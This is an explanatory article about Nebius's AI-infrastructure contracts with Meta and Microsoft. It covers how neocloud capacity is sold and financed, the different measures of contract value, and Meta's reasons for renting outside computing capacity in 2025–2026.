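# The Nebius–Meta AI infrastructure agreement of March 2026

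## What Nebius sells and how AI computing capacity is contracted

On 16 March 2026 Nebius, an Amsterdam company that rents out computing capacity for artificial intelligence, announced a five-year agreement with Meta worth up to about $27 billion. Nebius will supply $12 billion of dedicated capacity, meaning machines reserved for Meta alone, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform, with the first deliveries in early 2027. Meta has also committed to buy up to $15 billion of capacity in other Nebius clusters if Nebius has not sold it to other customers. Nebius (2026) said that it intended to sell this capacity to others. Meta Platforms, Inc. and Nebius, Inc., a wholly owned subsidiary of the listed Nebius Group, signed the agreement on 13 March, according to Nebius' *Form 6-K* (2026), the report that foreign companies listed in the United States use to disclose important events to the regulator.

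The $27 billion is the maximum total of payments spread over years, for machines that will start work in 2027 at the earliest. The value of that figure depends on what Nebius sells and how similar companies count their sales.

### What a neocloud owns, rents and sells

Nebius buys Nvidia's chips, puts them in data centres and charges other companies to train and run AI models on them. The trade's word for such a business is "neocloud", as The Next Web's *Nebius revenue grew 454%* explains. The chips are GPUs, processors that do very many calculations at once, and the product is usually a GPU cluster: many GPUs linked by a network fast enough that they can work as one machine. (The network is a large part of what the customer pays for. Training a big model splits a single job across thousands of chips, and the same number of chips scattered over several cities would not do.)

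A neocloud owns its chips, servers and network, but may own or rent the land and buildings. Nebius (2026) reported $7.1 billion of property and equipment at the end of March 2026, and $1.3 billion for the right to use leased assets. Nebius prefers to own its sites, but it also rents. According to the call transcript in MarketBeat's *Nebius Group Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026), its founder and chief executive, Arkady Volozh, told investors in May that sites it owned made up more than 75% of the power it had secured. In August it agreed to lease space in Newport, south Wales, from Vantage Data Centers, a data-centre landlord.

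A neocloud that rents a building avoids paying to construct it, but owes rent for years regardless of what its own customers do. Gerut (2025) reported in *CoreWeave’s earnings report highlights $56 billion in contracted revenue* that CoreWeave, Nebius's larger American rival, had $34 billion of future payments in late 2025 on leases that had not yet begun. Nebius is still exploring a third option, in which partners would pay for the machines and operate them, while Nebius would provide the software and the customers.

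In the first quarter of 2026, the direct cost of providing the service came to 26% of Nebius's revenue. Depreciation and amortization, which is mostly the yearly write-down of chips and other equipment, came to 53%. This matters when reading neocloud results because "adjusted EBITDA", a profit measure, leaves depreciation out. Nebius's adjusted EBITDA for the quarter was $129.5 million, but with depreciation counted, it had an operating loss of $128 million.

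Hyperscalers are the few very large technology companies that run data centres worldwide. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer access to AI chips alongside storage, databases and business software for all kinds of organisations, and profits from these other products help pay for new data centres. Nebius, by contrast, depends almost entirely on its AI cloud, which brought in 98% of group revenue in early 2026. Constellation Research's *Nebius’ Q2 revenue boom* (2026) reports that some of Nebius's strongest second-quarter deals came from customers who were already using a hyperscaler. Yet its largest known contracts are with Microsoft and Meta, which are hyperscalers themselves.

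### Selling by the slice and selling the whole cluster

A neocloud can sell the same cluster in two quite different ways.

A neocloud can run a shared cloud, which the industry calls multi-tenant. Software divides the machines among many customers, who each use as much capacity as they need for hours, weeks or months. The neocloud provides the tools for running jobs and the support staff, and it has to find new customers when others leave. Nebius also sells services on top of this, such as Token Factory, which runs openly available AI models for customers who do not want to manage chips.

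A neocloud can also reserve whole clusters for one customer over several years. These customers often want "bare metal", meaning servers without the neocloud's software, because they have their own engineers and software. They pay for the full term whether or not they use the servers. The $12 billion part of the Meta agreement is a sale of this kind.

In August 2026, Volozh said leases of up to six months were bringing in $40 million to $50 million a year for each megawatt of capacity, and medium-term leases $20 million to $25 million. Both are well above what Nebius earns on its existing contracts, about $12 million per megawatt across its 2026 capacity, according to The Energy Mag's *Nebius Group reports 454% revenue growth in Q2 2026* (2026). The $12 million figure mixes contracts of different ages and lengths, so it isn't simply the price of a long reservation. Nebius had also tried an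 auction, and its chief revenue officer, Marc Boroditsky, said the winning price was 15% above anything the company had seen before.

At the midpoint of each range, a cluster rented on short contracts at $45 million has to be occupied half the time to earn as much as one rented continuously for five years at $22.5 million. That is easy in a shortage, and Nebius was confident enough of demand to hold back 2027 capacity that Volozh said it could have sold at once. But a six-month contract fixes the price for only six months, while the chips last for years and every competitor is building capacity that could push prices down. A five-year contract protects the seller from that for longer. If the customer is rich, the contract is also much better security for a loan than a forecast of strong demand.

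The two ways of selling are less distinct than they were, because some AI cloud customers now sign very large contracts. Four deals that Nebius closed in the second quarter of 2026 and counts as part of its AI cloud averaged more than $1 billion each.

### A reservation from signature to expiry

A large reservation usually starts with a framework agreement, which sets the general terms. The parties then sign Orders under it, which are separate contracts that each set the capacity, term and price of one purchase. In the Meta agreement, each Order runs for five years. The supplier does not have to own any of the promised machines when it signs, and the customer may prepay part of the price at that point. About 70% of the deals Nebius signed in the second quarter of 2026 included a prepayment.

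The neocloud next secures a site and electricity. It either buys land and negotiates a power supply, or leases a building from a landlord who already has power. Nebius announced the land and up to 1.2 gigawatts of power for its Pennsylvania site together, long before the site could hold a customer's machines.

Nebius then buys the equipment, also well ahead. In May 2026 it raised its planned capital expenditure for the year (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) from $16–20 billion to $20–25 billion, citing capacity due to come online in the first half of 2027. Buying early also limits the risk from rising chip prices, which a supplier bears if it fixes its fee before buying the chips. Andrey Korolenko, the chief product and infrastructure officer, said higher component prices had added only a low single-digit percentage to the cost of the 2026 programme, because Nebius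 had secured much of the equipment in 2025 at the old prices.

The supplier delivers capacity in tranches, or successive batches, so the first can earn money while the last is still being built. Korolenko said that once a building has electricity, the supplier has to commission the data centre, build the network, build the clusters, install the platform and then bring the customer on. Revenue starts after these steps, which take a few months in total.

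From that point the customer pays a monthly fee and the supplier must provide an agreed level of service. Under typical service-level terms, the supplier commits to keeping the machines available for a minimum share of the time and reduces the bill if it falls short. The Meta agreement contains service-level commitments and also discounts the monthly fees if Nebius delivers late. Late delivery would therefore both delay Nebius's fees and reduce them.

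In 2025, CoreWeave had to lower its revenue forecast for the year from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion after an outside developer fell behind on a data centre. The contract kept its full value because the customer agreed to a new delivery schedule and a later expiry date. Gerut reports that CoreWeave's shares fell 6% in after-hours trading the day it cut the forecast, and that investors' other worries included rising debt.

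When a contract expires, the customer can leave, and the neocloud has to rent out chips that are several years old at whatever the market price is then. It therefore matters a great deal how soon the first contract covers the cost of the chips. For the deals it signed in the second quarter of 2026, Nebius's own calculation put the payback period at one year and ten months, based on that summer's very high prices.

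### One contract, several sums of money

Companies in this business describe the same contract with several different figures, and headlines tend to pick the largest.

Total contract value is everything the customer would pay over the full term if both sides fulfill the contract. Remaining performance obligations is an accounting figure for contracted revenue that the company has not yet earned. It falls as the company delivers and rises when it signs new contracts. CoreWeave also reports a "backlog", which adds other amounts that it expects to book as revenue, so its backlog is not quite comparable to another company's remaining performance obligations. Annualized run-rate revenue, or ARR, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It is a company measure that accounting rules do not define.

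Suppose that a small cloud firm signs a contract on 1 July 2026 to supply a laboratory with 10 megawatts of capacity, at $1 million per megawatt per month. It delivers 5 megawatts on 1 January 2027 and the other 5 on 1 July 2027, and each tranche runs for five years. The total contract value is 10 megawatts × $1 million × 60 months, or $600 million. In millions of dollars, the measures then move like this:

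| Date | Total contract value | Revenue earned so far | Remaining performance obligations | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | 600 | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| 31 March 2027 | 600 | 15 | 585 | 60 |
| 31 December 2027 | 600 | 90 | 510 | 120 |
| 31 December 2031 | 600 | 570 | 30 | 120 |

At the end of 2027, the firm can truthfully describe this as a $600 million, $510 million, $120 million or $90 million contract. In the last row, ARR is still $120 million on the final day of 2031, although the first tranche expires that night and only $30 million is left to earn. ARR measures the current pace of sales and doesn't show whether that pace will last.

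If the second tranche arrives three months late and the laboratory agrees to a later expiry, as CoreWeave's customer did, the total contract value stays at $600 million. Revenue in 2027, however, drops from $90 million to $75 million.

If the laboratory prepays $60 million at signing, the firm has the cash in 2026 but no revenue from the deal yet. Accountants record the payment as deferred revenue, a liability, because the firm still owes the service.

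Nebius's own figures show the same gaps on a bigger scale. S&P Global (2026) counted more than $45 billion of long-term agreements in June 2026, when analysts expected revenue of $3.4 billion for the year. Revenue has since grown quickly, reaching $980.8 million in the third quarter according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026), but at that pace Nebius would still need more than eleven years to earn $45 billion. The contracts depend on capacity that Nebius has yet to build. The same is true of CoreWeave, which has a backlog of $104 billion and quarterly revenue of $2.58 billion, according to StorageNewsletter's *Nebius* (2026).

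ARR is also higher than revenue when sales are growing, because it reflects the pace of sales at the end of a period. Nebius's AI business took in $390 million in the first quarter of 2026, or $1.56 billion annualized, but its sales rose during the quarter and the company reported ARR of $1.9 billion at the end of March. For the same reason, Nebius's May forecasts of $7–9 billion in ARR at the end of 2026 and $3–3.4 billion in revenue for the full year are consistent.

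### Why capacity comes in megawatts

AI computing capacity is measured in megawatts because a site's power supply is hard to enlarge, while the chips inside change every year or two. If one chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, needs 2 kilowatts, a megawatt runs 500 of them. If its successor needs 3 kilowatts, the same megawatt runs about 330, each of them faster. An operator planning for 2028 knows how much power it will have long before it knows which chips it will use. A price per megawatt, unlike a price per chip, can also be compared across chip generations.

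Reports on Nebius's capacity often use two measures of power, contracted and connected. Contracted power is electricity that Nebius has secured by agreement. Connected power is electricity already supplied to finished data centres, though not necessarily to working chips. In its call on the second quarter of 2025, reproduced by Fintool (2025), Nebius described it as "either active or ready for GPU deployment". In August 2026 Nebius expected to have 5 gigawatts contracted and between 0.8 and 1 gigawatt connected by the end of the year. It expected almost all of the 5 gigawatts to come online over the following three to three and a half years. Euronext's *Nebius powers past estimates* (2026) estimates that 1 gigawatt is enough for roughly 750,000 American homes.

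Most of the 5 gigawatts will have no data centre attached at the end of 2026, so multiplying it by $12 million per megawatt, which gives $60 billion a year, would overstate revenue at that point. Connected power is a better guide, but it also includes capacity that is not yet earning money. Dividing the ARR target of $7–9 billion by the same $12 million gives about 580 to 750 megawatts earning money in December, somewhat less than the 800 to 1,000 that Nebius expected to have connected. This estimate is rough because the two megawatt figures may not count quite the same thing, but the few months of installation that Korolenko mentioned would produce a gap like this.

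## From Yandex to contracts with Microsoft and Meta, 2022 to 2025

Nebius Group was formerly Yandex N.V., the Dutch parent of the Russian internet company Yandex. Volozh co-founded Yandex in 1997 as a search engine, and it later added taxis, maps, online shopping, self-driving cars and cloud computing. Yandex N.V. listed its shares on Nasdaq in 2011. In November 2021 investors valued the group at about $30 billion.

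Nasdaq suspended trading in Yandex's shares on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In June the European Union sanctioned Volozh, and he resigned from all his posts at Yandex. He publicly condemned the war in August 2023. He later said he had waited so long because he first wanted to move 1,000 employees who wished to leave Russia. The EU lifted the sanctions in March 2024, and by then Yandex N.V. had agreed to sell nearly everything it owned.

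### The sale of the Russian business

Yandex N.V. signed the agreement to sell its Russian business on 4 February 2024. The business's new main owner was the fund Consortium.First, whose members were Russian companies and funds not under Western sanctions. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that the oil company Lukoil controlled one member. The businesses sold made up more than 95% of the group's revenue, assets and employees, according to Nebius' *Form 20-F* (2025), its annual report to the American regulator.

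The deal valued Yandex's Russian businesses at about $5.4 billion. It was the largest corporate exit from Russia since the invasion of Ukraine, though at a large discount, according to Reuters' *Russia's Yandex reports record annual revenues for 2024* (2025). The businesses took in 1.1 trillion roubles in 2024, or roughly $12 billion, so the buyers paid less than half of one year's revenue. Russian rules at the time required sellers from countries that Moscow considered unfriendly to accept a discount of at least 50%.

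The buyers paid in two stages, in May and July 2024. The company received a total of $2.8 billion in cash and 162.5 million of its own shares, according to Yandex N.V.'s *YNV announces successful completion of the divestment of its Russia-based businesses*. Those shares were about 45% of all its shares and, based on the deal's headline figures, cost the company around $16 each. It kept them as treasury shares instead of cancelling them. A company can later give treasury shares to employees or sell them to new investors.

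The company gained less than the $2.8 billion because the Russian businesses took their own cash with them. Net of that cash, the sale brought in about $1.47 billion, according to the accounts Nebius published in February 2026.

### What the company kept and how it first raised money

The company kept a data centre in Finland, a young AI cloud unit called Nebius and three smaller businesses (Data Center Dynamics, *AI infrastructure drives triple digit revenue growth at Nebius but losses continue*, 2025). Toloka supplies training data to AI developers, TripleTen retrains people for technology jobs, and Avride develops self-driving cars and delivery robots. The company also held 28% of ClickHouse, a database firm that began as an internal Yandex project.

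About 1,300 employees remained in July 2024. By March 2025 there were 1,371, most of them engineers. They had experience running data centres and designing servers for a very large internet company, but the cloud they were now selling was new. The Finnish site was modest. In 2024 Nebius announced that it would triple the site's capacity to 75 megawatts, which implies a starting capacity of about 25.

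Yandex N.V. left the Moscow Exchange in July 2024 and changed its name to Nebius Group in August, with Volozh as chief executive. It kept its Nasdaq listing, and trading resumed on 21 October, almost 32 months after the suspension. The listing was probably as useful as the data centre to a company about to spend billions on chips, because it let Nebius sell shares and debt to a wide pool of investors within days, as it did repeatedly in 2025.

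When trading resumed, Nebius had about $2 billion in cash and expected to have more than 20,000 GPUs in place by the end of the year (Nebius, 2024). In December it raised another $700 million from investors including the venture capital firm Accel, the asset manager Orbis and Nvidia. The investment gave Nvidia a small stake in Nebius, which was also its customer.

Nebius raised money more easily than it found customers. In October 2024 it expected annualized run-rate revenue of $170–190 million at the end of the year, but its AI business reached only $90 million in December. Nebius (2025) explained that winning customers had taken longer than planned, while it was still building a sales team and moving existing customers to new software. The whole group's revenue in 2024 was $117.5 million. Later accounts show $91.5 million for that year because Nebius removed Toloka's sales after losing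 its voting majority in Toloka in 2025.

### Revenue and capacity in 2025

Nebius added capacity by renting space in other companies' data centres for clusters in Kansas City and Iceland, and by extending its own site in Finland. In February 2025 it signed for its first "built-to-suit" facility, in Vineland, New Jersey, which a developer would build to Nebius's design. Vineland could grow in phases to 300 megawatts, four times the planned size of the Finnish site, and Nebius hoped to start the first clusters there as early as that summer. In the autumn of 2025 Nebius opened in Israel and Britain.

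Its customers at this point were mostly young AI companies. They included Cursor, which makes a code editor, and Black Forest Labs, which develops models that generate images. Nebius wrote in its annual report that it hoped to add the leading AI laboratories and large technology companies. Quarterly figures from Nebius (2025), from TechInformed (2025) and from the February 2026 accounts show how quickly sales grew, and how much faster spending did (in millions of dollars; the first quarter is the half-year figure less the second quarter):

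| 2025 | Revenue | Purchases of property and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 50.9 | 543.9 |
| Second quarter | 105.1 | 510.6 |
| Third quarter | 146.1 | 955.5 |
| Fourth quarter | 227.7 | 2,056.0 |
| Full year | 529.8 | 4,066.0 |

Revenue in 2025 was almost six times that of 2024. Annualized run-rate revenue reached $1.2 billion in December, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Nebius Group N.V. Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call* (2026). That exceeded both Nebius's February forecast of $750 million to $1 billion and the range of $900 million to $1.1 billion it set in August.

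Nebius still had an operating loss of $596 million in 2025, but it reported a $29 million profit from continuing operations because it revalued its stakes in other companies upwards by $599 million. That gain brought in no cash and was unrelated to renting out GPUs.

Nebius was short of customers in December 2024, but by the third quarter of 2025 it had sold all its capacity. Potential deals worth $4 billion entered its sales pipeline that quarter, and it could close only some of them. Boroditsky told investors in November that he was learning to say no to customers.

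Nebius responded by raising its targets for power. In August 2025 it was working to secure more than 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026, and by November the target was 2.5 gigawatts. On the November call, reproduced in Nebius' *NBIS Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Volozh said that land and electricity make up only about 1% of the cost of bringing capacity into service. The building, with its cooling and electrical equipment, accounts for another 18–20%, and the GPUs for the remaining 80%.

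Volozh based his plan on these proportions. Nebius would secure as much power as it could, build as many data centres as it could afford, and buy GPUs only for demand that was under contract or clearly visible. If demand weakened, it could stop before spending most of the money. The plan's weakness is that Nebius must judge which demand is "clearly visible", although a long contract with a rich customer removes much of the guesswork.

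### The Microsoft contract

On 8 September 2025 Nebius, Inc., the subsidiary that later signed with Meta, agreed to supply Microsoft with dedicated GPU capacity at Vineland for five years. Nebius valued the contract at about $17.4 billion through 2031. Microsoft also had the option to buy further services or capacity, which would bring the total to about $19.4 billion. Many headlines used the higher figure.

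Spread evenly over five years, $17.4 billion comes to about $3.5 billion a year, more than six times Nebius's total revenue in 2025. If Microsoft's capacity filled all 300 megawatts that Nebius had planned for Vineland, Microsoft would pay about $11.6 million a year per megawatt, close to the $12 million average across Nebius's capacity in 2026. If the contract covers less than the whole site, the price per megawatt is higher.

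Nebius was to deliver the capacity in tranches during 2025 and 2026. The site would open with about 100 megawatts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nebius inks $3B data center deal with Meta after missing revenue expectations* (2025). Nebius had delivered the first tranche by 11 November. Its finance chief, Dado Alonso, said then that the rest would follow in 2026, more than half of them in the second half. The contract would therefore add almost nothing to 2025 revenue and would not bring in a full year's fees until 2027.

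A schedule weighted towards late 2026 left Nebius exposed to delays, and the contract put much of the cost of a delay on Nebius. It provided for liquidated damages, which are sums the parties fix in advance so that the customer need not prove its loss. Microsoft could also terminate a late tranche, but only if Nebius neither delivered it within a grace period nor provided capacity elsewhere. The rest of the contract would continue.

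The right to offer capacity elsewhere is more useful to a supplier with several large sites than to one that is sold out, as Nebius was that autumn. Microsoft could drop only the late tranche, but this might still seriously hurt Nebius, which could already have ordered the chips for it. Nebius could rent those chips to someone else during a shortage, perhaps at a higher price, but in a glut it would still have the debt and no customer to replace Microsoft. Nebius did run into delays in New Jersey in 2026.

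Either company could also end the whole agreement if the other went out of business, or committed a material breach and did not fix it within 60 days. The parties made an exception for Chapter 11, the American procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts. If Nebius, Inc. entered Chapter 11 and was reorganising, or transferring the agreement to a solvent company, Microsoft could not end the agreement over the bankruptcy. Lenders have good reason to like this exception, because they most need the contract as security when the borrower is in trouble.

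Under a further condition that got little attention, neither side had to meet its obligations until Nebius confirmed to Microsoft that it had secured whatever additional financing the project needed. On the day of the announcement, the $17.4 billion therefore depended on Nebius raising a great deal of money.

### How Nebius paid for the work

Nebius said in September that it would pay for the equipment with cash from the contract and debt secured against it. The company expected Microsoft's credit to help it get better terms from lenders.

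The first money came from other investors. The announcement had set off a sharp rally, and by 23 September the shares had risen 249% since the start of the year to a record $106.60, according to S&P Global (2025). Nebius used the higher price that month to sell new shares at $92.50 each and about $3.16 billion of convertible notes, which are debt that holders may exchange for shares on set terms. Each $1,000 of notes converts into 7.2072 shares, according to the terms reproduced by Invest24, so a holder who converts in effect pays $138.75 a share, 50% above the price in the share sale.

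If the share price stays below $138.75, holders will normally choose repayment when the notes fall due, and Nebius will have to find the cash. If the price rises well above that level, they will convert. Nebius will then keep the cash but have to issue about 22.8 million shares, reducing existing shareholders' stakes. Both outcomes have a cost for those shareholders, but they would prefer conversion.

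Nebius had already sold $1 billion of convertible notes in the second quarter. Over all of 2025, it raised $4.16 billion from convertible notes and $1.15 billion from selling shares, according to its accounts. The accounts also include the cost of issuing treasury shares, which suggests that the shares Nebius sold in September came from the stock it had received in the Yandex sale. If so, it resold shares for $92.50 each that had cost it about $16, and the gain would have offset some of the discount it accepted when it left Russia.

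Nebius reported no proceeds in 2025 from debt secured on its customers' contracts. Alonso said in November that the company was still raising this debt.

Customers started to contribute cash in the fourth quarter, when upfront payments under long-term agreements lifted operating cash flow to $834 million. Deferred revenue, which can also include advance bills that customers have yet to pay, rose by $1.57 billion. Nebius had probably not collected all of that by the end of December, because the amount customers owed it also rose by $633 million, nearly three times the quarter's revenue. Subtracting this increase from the rise in deferred revenue leaves roughly $930 million in cash, without which operating cash flow would have been about negative $100 million.

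Investors supplied most of the cash in 2025, about $5.3 billion before costs, and customers supplied much less. Volozh presented the large contracts as a way to change that balance. He said the Microsoft deal was attractive in its own right and would also help Nebius expand its AI cloud faster. In November he described the big contracts as a source of financing for the cloud business, which he considered the company's real opportunity. But every megawatt reserved for Microsoft is one that Nebius can't rent to the smaller companies it hopes to build the business on. When an investor raised this problem on the call, Boroditsky agreed that Nebius had to serve a varied set of customers. He had said earlier that it would divide new capacity according to the economics of each deal.

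### Meta's first order

Volozh had said in September that he expected more contracts like Microsoft's. The next came two months later from Meta, which was renting capacity to supplement its own data centres. Nebius (2025) announced the order on 11 November and valued it at about $3 billion over five years.

The Form 6-K that Nebius filed the next day was more exact. Meta would take two dedicated clusters for five years, for about $2.9 billion in total. Nebius would deliver one tranche in December 2025 and the other in February 2026. (SiliconANGLE gave the term as three years, and some later reports date the order to 2024. The filing contradicts both.)

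Meta's $2.9 billion order was about a sixth the size of Microsoft's. But once both clusters were running, Meta would pay an average of about $580 million a year, more than Nebius's entire revenue in 2025.

As in the Microsoft contract, Nebius carried the risk of delay. Meta would pay lower fees if a cluster arrived late. The rights to end the contract early differed between the December and February tranches, so trouble with one cluster would not necessarily have put the other at risk. The schedule was much easier than Microsoft's. Nebius had three months to deploy everything for Meta, whereas it had to keep delivering to Microsoft through the end of 2026, in a building that was still being expanded.

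Nebius met it, or came close. According to MarketBeat's summary of the February 2026 call, Nebius reported that Meta's capacity was fully deployed. Meta therefore had some evidence of Nebius's performance before signing the much larger agreement in March.

Volozh told investors that demand was "overwhelming" and that Nebius's available capacity had limited the size of the contract. As the seller, he had an incentive to say this, and Meta did not publicly confirm it, but the timing is consistent with his account. A supplier can deliver two clusters within three months only if the power and most of the construction are already in place, and Nebius had little of either left to sell. Four months later, Meta committed to $12 billion of dedicated capacity, about four times the value of the earlier order, starting in 2027, when Nebius would have new sites.

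In November Nebius predicted annualized run-rate revenue of $7–9 billion by the end of 2026, and Boroditsky said that more than half of it was already booked. The Microsoft and Meta contracts together are worth about $4.1 billion a year ($3.5 billion and $580 million), just over half of the forecast's midpoint. But Microsoft's part would count in full only if Nebius delivered every tranche by December 2026.

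### Why the shares fell in November 2025

Nebius announced the Meta contract together with its third-quarter results. Its shares rose 2.7% before the market opened on 11 November and then swung in both directions, according to Reuters' *AI Cloud Firm Nebius Signs $3 Billion Deal with Meta* (2025). They closed 7% lower. The results probably disappointed investors more than the contract did.

Revenue was $146.1 million. Analysts had expected $155 million according to SiliconANGLE, or $157 million according to the Bloomberg average quoted in Oninvest's *Nebius closed a $3 billion deal with Meta* (2025). The net loss was $119.6 million, about $20 million more than forecast.

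A shortfall of $9–11 million is small next to a $2.9 billion contract, and it doesn't necessarily mean that customers were losing interest. If a batch of capacity would earn $10 million a month and starts one month late, the quarter's revenue falls short by about that much. Nebius also narrowed its full-year forecast from $450–630 million to $500–550 million, and Alonso said the company expected to land in the middle of the new range rather than at the top because of when capacity would come online. An investor could still reasonably worry, because Nebius had just signed two contracts with penalties for late delivery and was telling the market that it could not predict its delivery dates very precisely.

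Nebius bought $955.5 million of property and equipment in the third quarter, up from $172.1 million a year earlier. With seven weeks of the year left, it also raised its 2025 capital expenditure forecast from about $2 billion to about $5 billion. It had spent $2 billion by the end of September, so the new forecast meant spending about $3 billion in the last three months. It actually spent $2.1 billion in that period, more than double the third-quarter total. Almost none of the revenue from Microsoft and Meta would arrive until 2026.

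Nebius said on the same day that it would raise part of the money through an "at-the-market" programme, which lets a company sell shares gradually on the exchange at the current market price. The programme would cover up to 25 million shares, about a tenth of those outstanding, worth roughly $2.7 billion at the previous day's price. One investor asked on the call why Nebius wanted this so soon after the September sale, given that it would dilute existing shareholders further. Alonso replied that the company wanted more ways to access the market when it needed to and would remain "dilution sensitive".

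Nebius had not built enough capacity, which limited both how much it could sell to Meta and how much revenue it could report. To build faster, it had to spend more and therefore issue more shares and debt before the new sites earned anything. A shareholder could accept all of Volozh's claims about demand and still conclude that each share was now worth less, if the cost of meeting that demand had risen by more than the Meta order would bring in.

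Expectations were also high, as the company's market value had risen fourfold in 2025, to $27.6 billion, and Volozh had already told investors to expect more large contracts. The share price therefore probably reflected some of the value of Meta's order before investors knew who the customer was. CoreWeave had cut its own revenue forecast the evening before because of a late data centre, which probably also hurt the shares of Nebius, a smaller rival in the same business. One day's trading is not enough to separate these effects.

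## Why Meta rented capacity in 2025 and early 2026

Meta's November 2025 order with Nebius was small compared with its spending on its own data centres. Meta's capital expenditure that year was $72.22 billion, according to Meta (2026), up from about $39 billion in 2024. In January 2026 Meta forecast $115–135 billion for the year, and it had not changed that forecast when it signed the larger agreement with Nebius in March.

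Even the low end of that range was about equal to the $115.8 billion in cash that Meta's business generated in 2025. But in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), its finance chief, Susan Li, said she expected the business to generate enough cash to cover the year's infrastructure. She said Meta would sometimes borrow as well, and might eventually have more debt than cash. At the end of 2025, it had $81.6 billion in cash and marketable securities and $58.7 billion of debt.

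Meta could therefore afford to build its own computing capacity. Its executives said it rented because it needed capacity sooner than it could build it.

### What the computing was for

Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising, which brought in $58.1 billion of its $59.9 billion revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025. Some of its largest AI models rank content, choosing which posts, videos and ads each person sees. In that quarter Meta doubled the number of GPUs it used to train GEM, its main model for ranking ads. It also changed the design of its ranking models so they could use longer records of each person's activity. Li said the two changes together raised ad clicks on Facebook by 3.5% and conversions on Instagram, meaning purchases and other actions advertisers want, by more than 1%.

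GEM is too big and expensive to run every time someone opens an app. Meta instead uses it to teach smaller models, which then pick the ads. Li thought the large models could still improve with more computing power. One percent of the quarter's ad revenue was about $580 million, which happens to be what Meta's November order from Nebius costs in a year. (A 1% rise in conversions doesn't bring in exactly 1% more revenue, but the comparison gives a sense of scale.)

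Meta also needed capacity to train general-purpose models at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the research group at the centre of its rebuilt AI programme. The company attributed the higher capital expenditure in 2026 to its existing business and this group. The group was about six months old in January, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said its first models and products would come out over the following months.

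Finished AI products also need computing power, and more of it as more people use them. Every day, hundreds of millions of people were already watching videos that Meta's AI had dubbed into their language. Its chat agents for businesses, available in Mexico and the Philippines, were handling over a million conversations a week. But Zuckerberg told investors that advertising would remain by far the biggest source of growth for the next couple of years.

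Meta could measure fairly well how extra chips affected its ads. It had much less evidence for estimating how much capacity its new models and products would need, because most of them did not exist yet. This made it hard to decide in 2025 how large a building to open in 2028.

### What executives told investors about the shortage

By October 2025, while planning for 2026, Meta had concluded that its computing needs had "continued to expand meaningfully", even compared with its expectations three months earlier (Meta, 2025). It planned to meet them by building its own capacity and by contracting with outside cloud providers.

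In January, Li said in the question-and-answer session published by Meta (2026) that demand for computing across the company had grown faster than supply in 2025. Cloud contracts would add a good deal of capacity in 2026, but she expected the shortage to last through much of the year, until more of Meta's own facilities opened. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), she said that much of the year's capital expenditure would pay for capacity that would not come online until 2027 or later, so Meta had been signing cloud deals to fill the gap. She said cloud providers could supply capacity very quickly, especially if they already had machines waiting.

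An analyst asked whether Meta's "reliance on third-party cloud partners" was temporary, until Prometheus and its other large new data centres opened. Li did not say whether it was, but said Meta compared cost, timing, room to expand and how far it could customise the equipment. She said Meta's own data centres were more efficient and easier to customise, and secured supply for the long term.

Executives have some reason to blame a shortage of capacity, since investors would rather hear that demand is strong than that the company planned badly. Both could be true of Meta. Li's account does fit the November order, for which Nebius promised to deliver both clusters within about three months.

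The shortage explains the March agreement less well. Nebius will deliver the agreement's first capacity in early 2027, later than Meta expected its own new facilities to ease the shortage. Uncertainty about later demand is probably a better explanation. Li said in January that Meta was adding capacity for the range of demand it might have in 2027 and beyond, and listed cloud contracts among the ways it was keeping its plans flexible.

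### The outside contracts signed before 16 March 2026

Meta was already a CoreWeave customer before the shortage of 2025, under a framework agreement from December 2023. On 25 September 2025 the two companies signed a new order under that agreement, worth up to about $14.2 billion through December 2031, according to TipRanks' *CoreWeave says Meta initially committed to pay up to $14.2B*, which quotes CoreWeave's regulatory filing. CoreWeave earns the full amount only if it delivers the capacity and keeps it available. Meta also has an option to expand the order considerably through 2032.

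The evidence for the Google contract is weaker. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta signs over US$10 billion cloud deal with Google, source says* (2025), a single unnamed source told Reuters in August 2025 that Meta had agreed to pay Google more than $10 billion over six years, and neither company immediately responded. The contract covers storage, networking and other services as well as servers. Novet and Vanian's *Google scores six-year Meta cloud deal worth over $15 billion* cites two people with knowledge of the deal and gives the same value and term; its headline figure is in Australian dollars. All these people spoke anonymously because the terms were confidential, and the value has not been officially disclosed.

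| Date | Supplier | Value | Term | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (reported) | Google Cloud | More than $10 billion | Six years | BNN Bloomberg; Novet and Vanian |
| 25 September 2025 (signed) | CoreWeave | Up to about $14.2 billion | To 14 December 2031 | TipRanks, quoting CoreWeave's filing |
| 11 November 2025 (announced) | Nebius | About $2.9 billion | Five years | Nebius's Form 6-K |

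Oracle was another supplier. Press reports in September 2025 described talks with Meta over a cloud contract worth roughly $20 billion. In December, Oracle named Meta among the customers whose new commitments had raised its contracted revenue, but gave no separate figure for Meta. Meta had evidently signed a contract by then, but its value may differ from the $20 billion reported during the talks.

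The three contracts in the table total about $27 billion, which is close to the headline value of the March agreement with Nebius only by coincidence.

### What Meta's filings add

At the end of 2025 Meta had $131.05 billion of contractual commitments, according to InvestSkill's *META 10-K Deep Dive*, an automated analysis that quotes Meta's annual report. Meta does not name its cloud suppliers in its summary of these commitments, but the three contracts in the table would make up about a fifth of the total if their full value counted. The rest includes orders for servers, data-centre construction and consumer devices, along with any unannounced cloud contracts.

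Meta had a further $103.77 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres, space in other companies' data centres and network equipment. It had added nearly half of that in a single quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026). A company that leases a data centre doesn't have to build it but, unlike a cloud customer, still installs and runs its own servers.

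Both totals rose sharply in early 2026. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) shows that, as of 31 March, the company had $237.67 billion in contractual commitments it could not cancel and $182.88 billion in leases that had not yet begun. Meta listed outside cloud capacity first among the main uses of these commitments, but did not give its share of the total.

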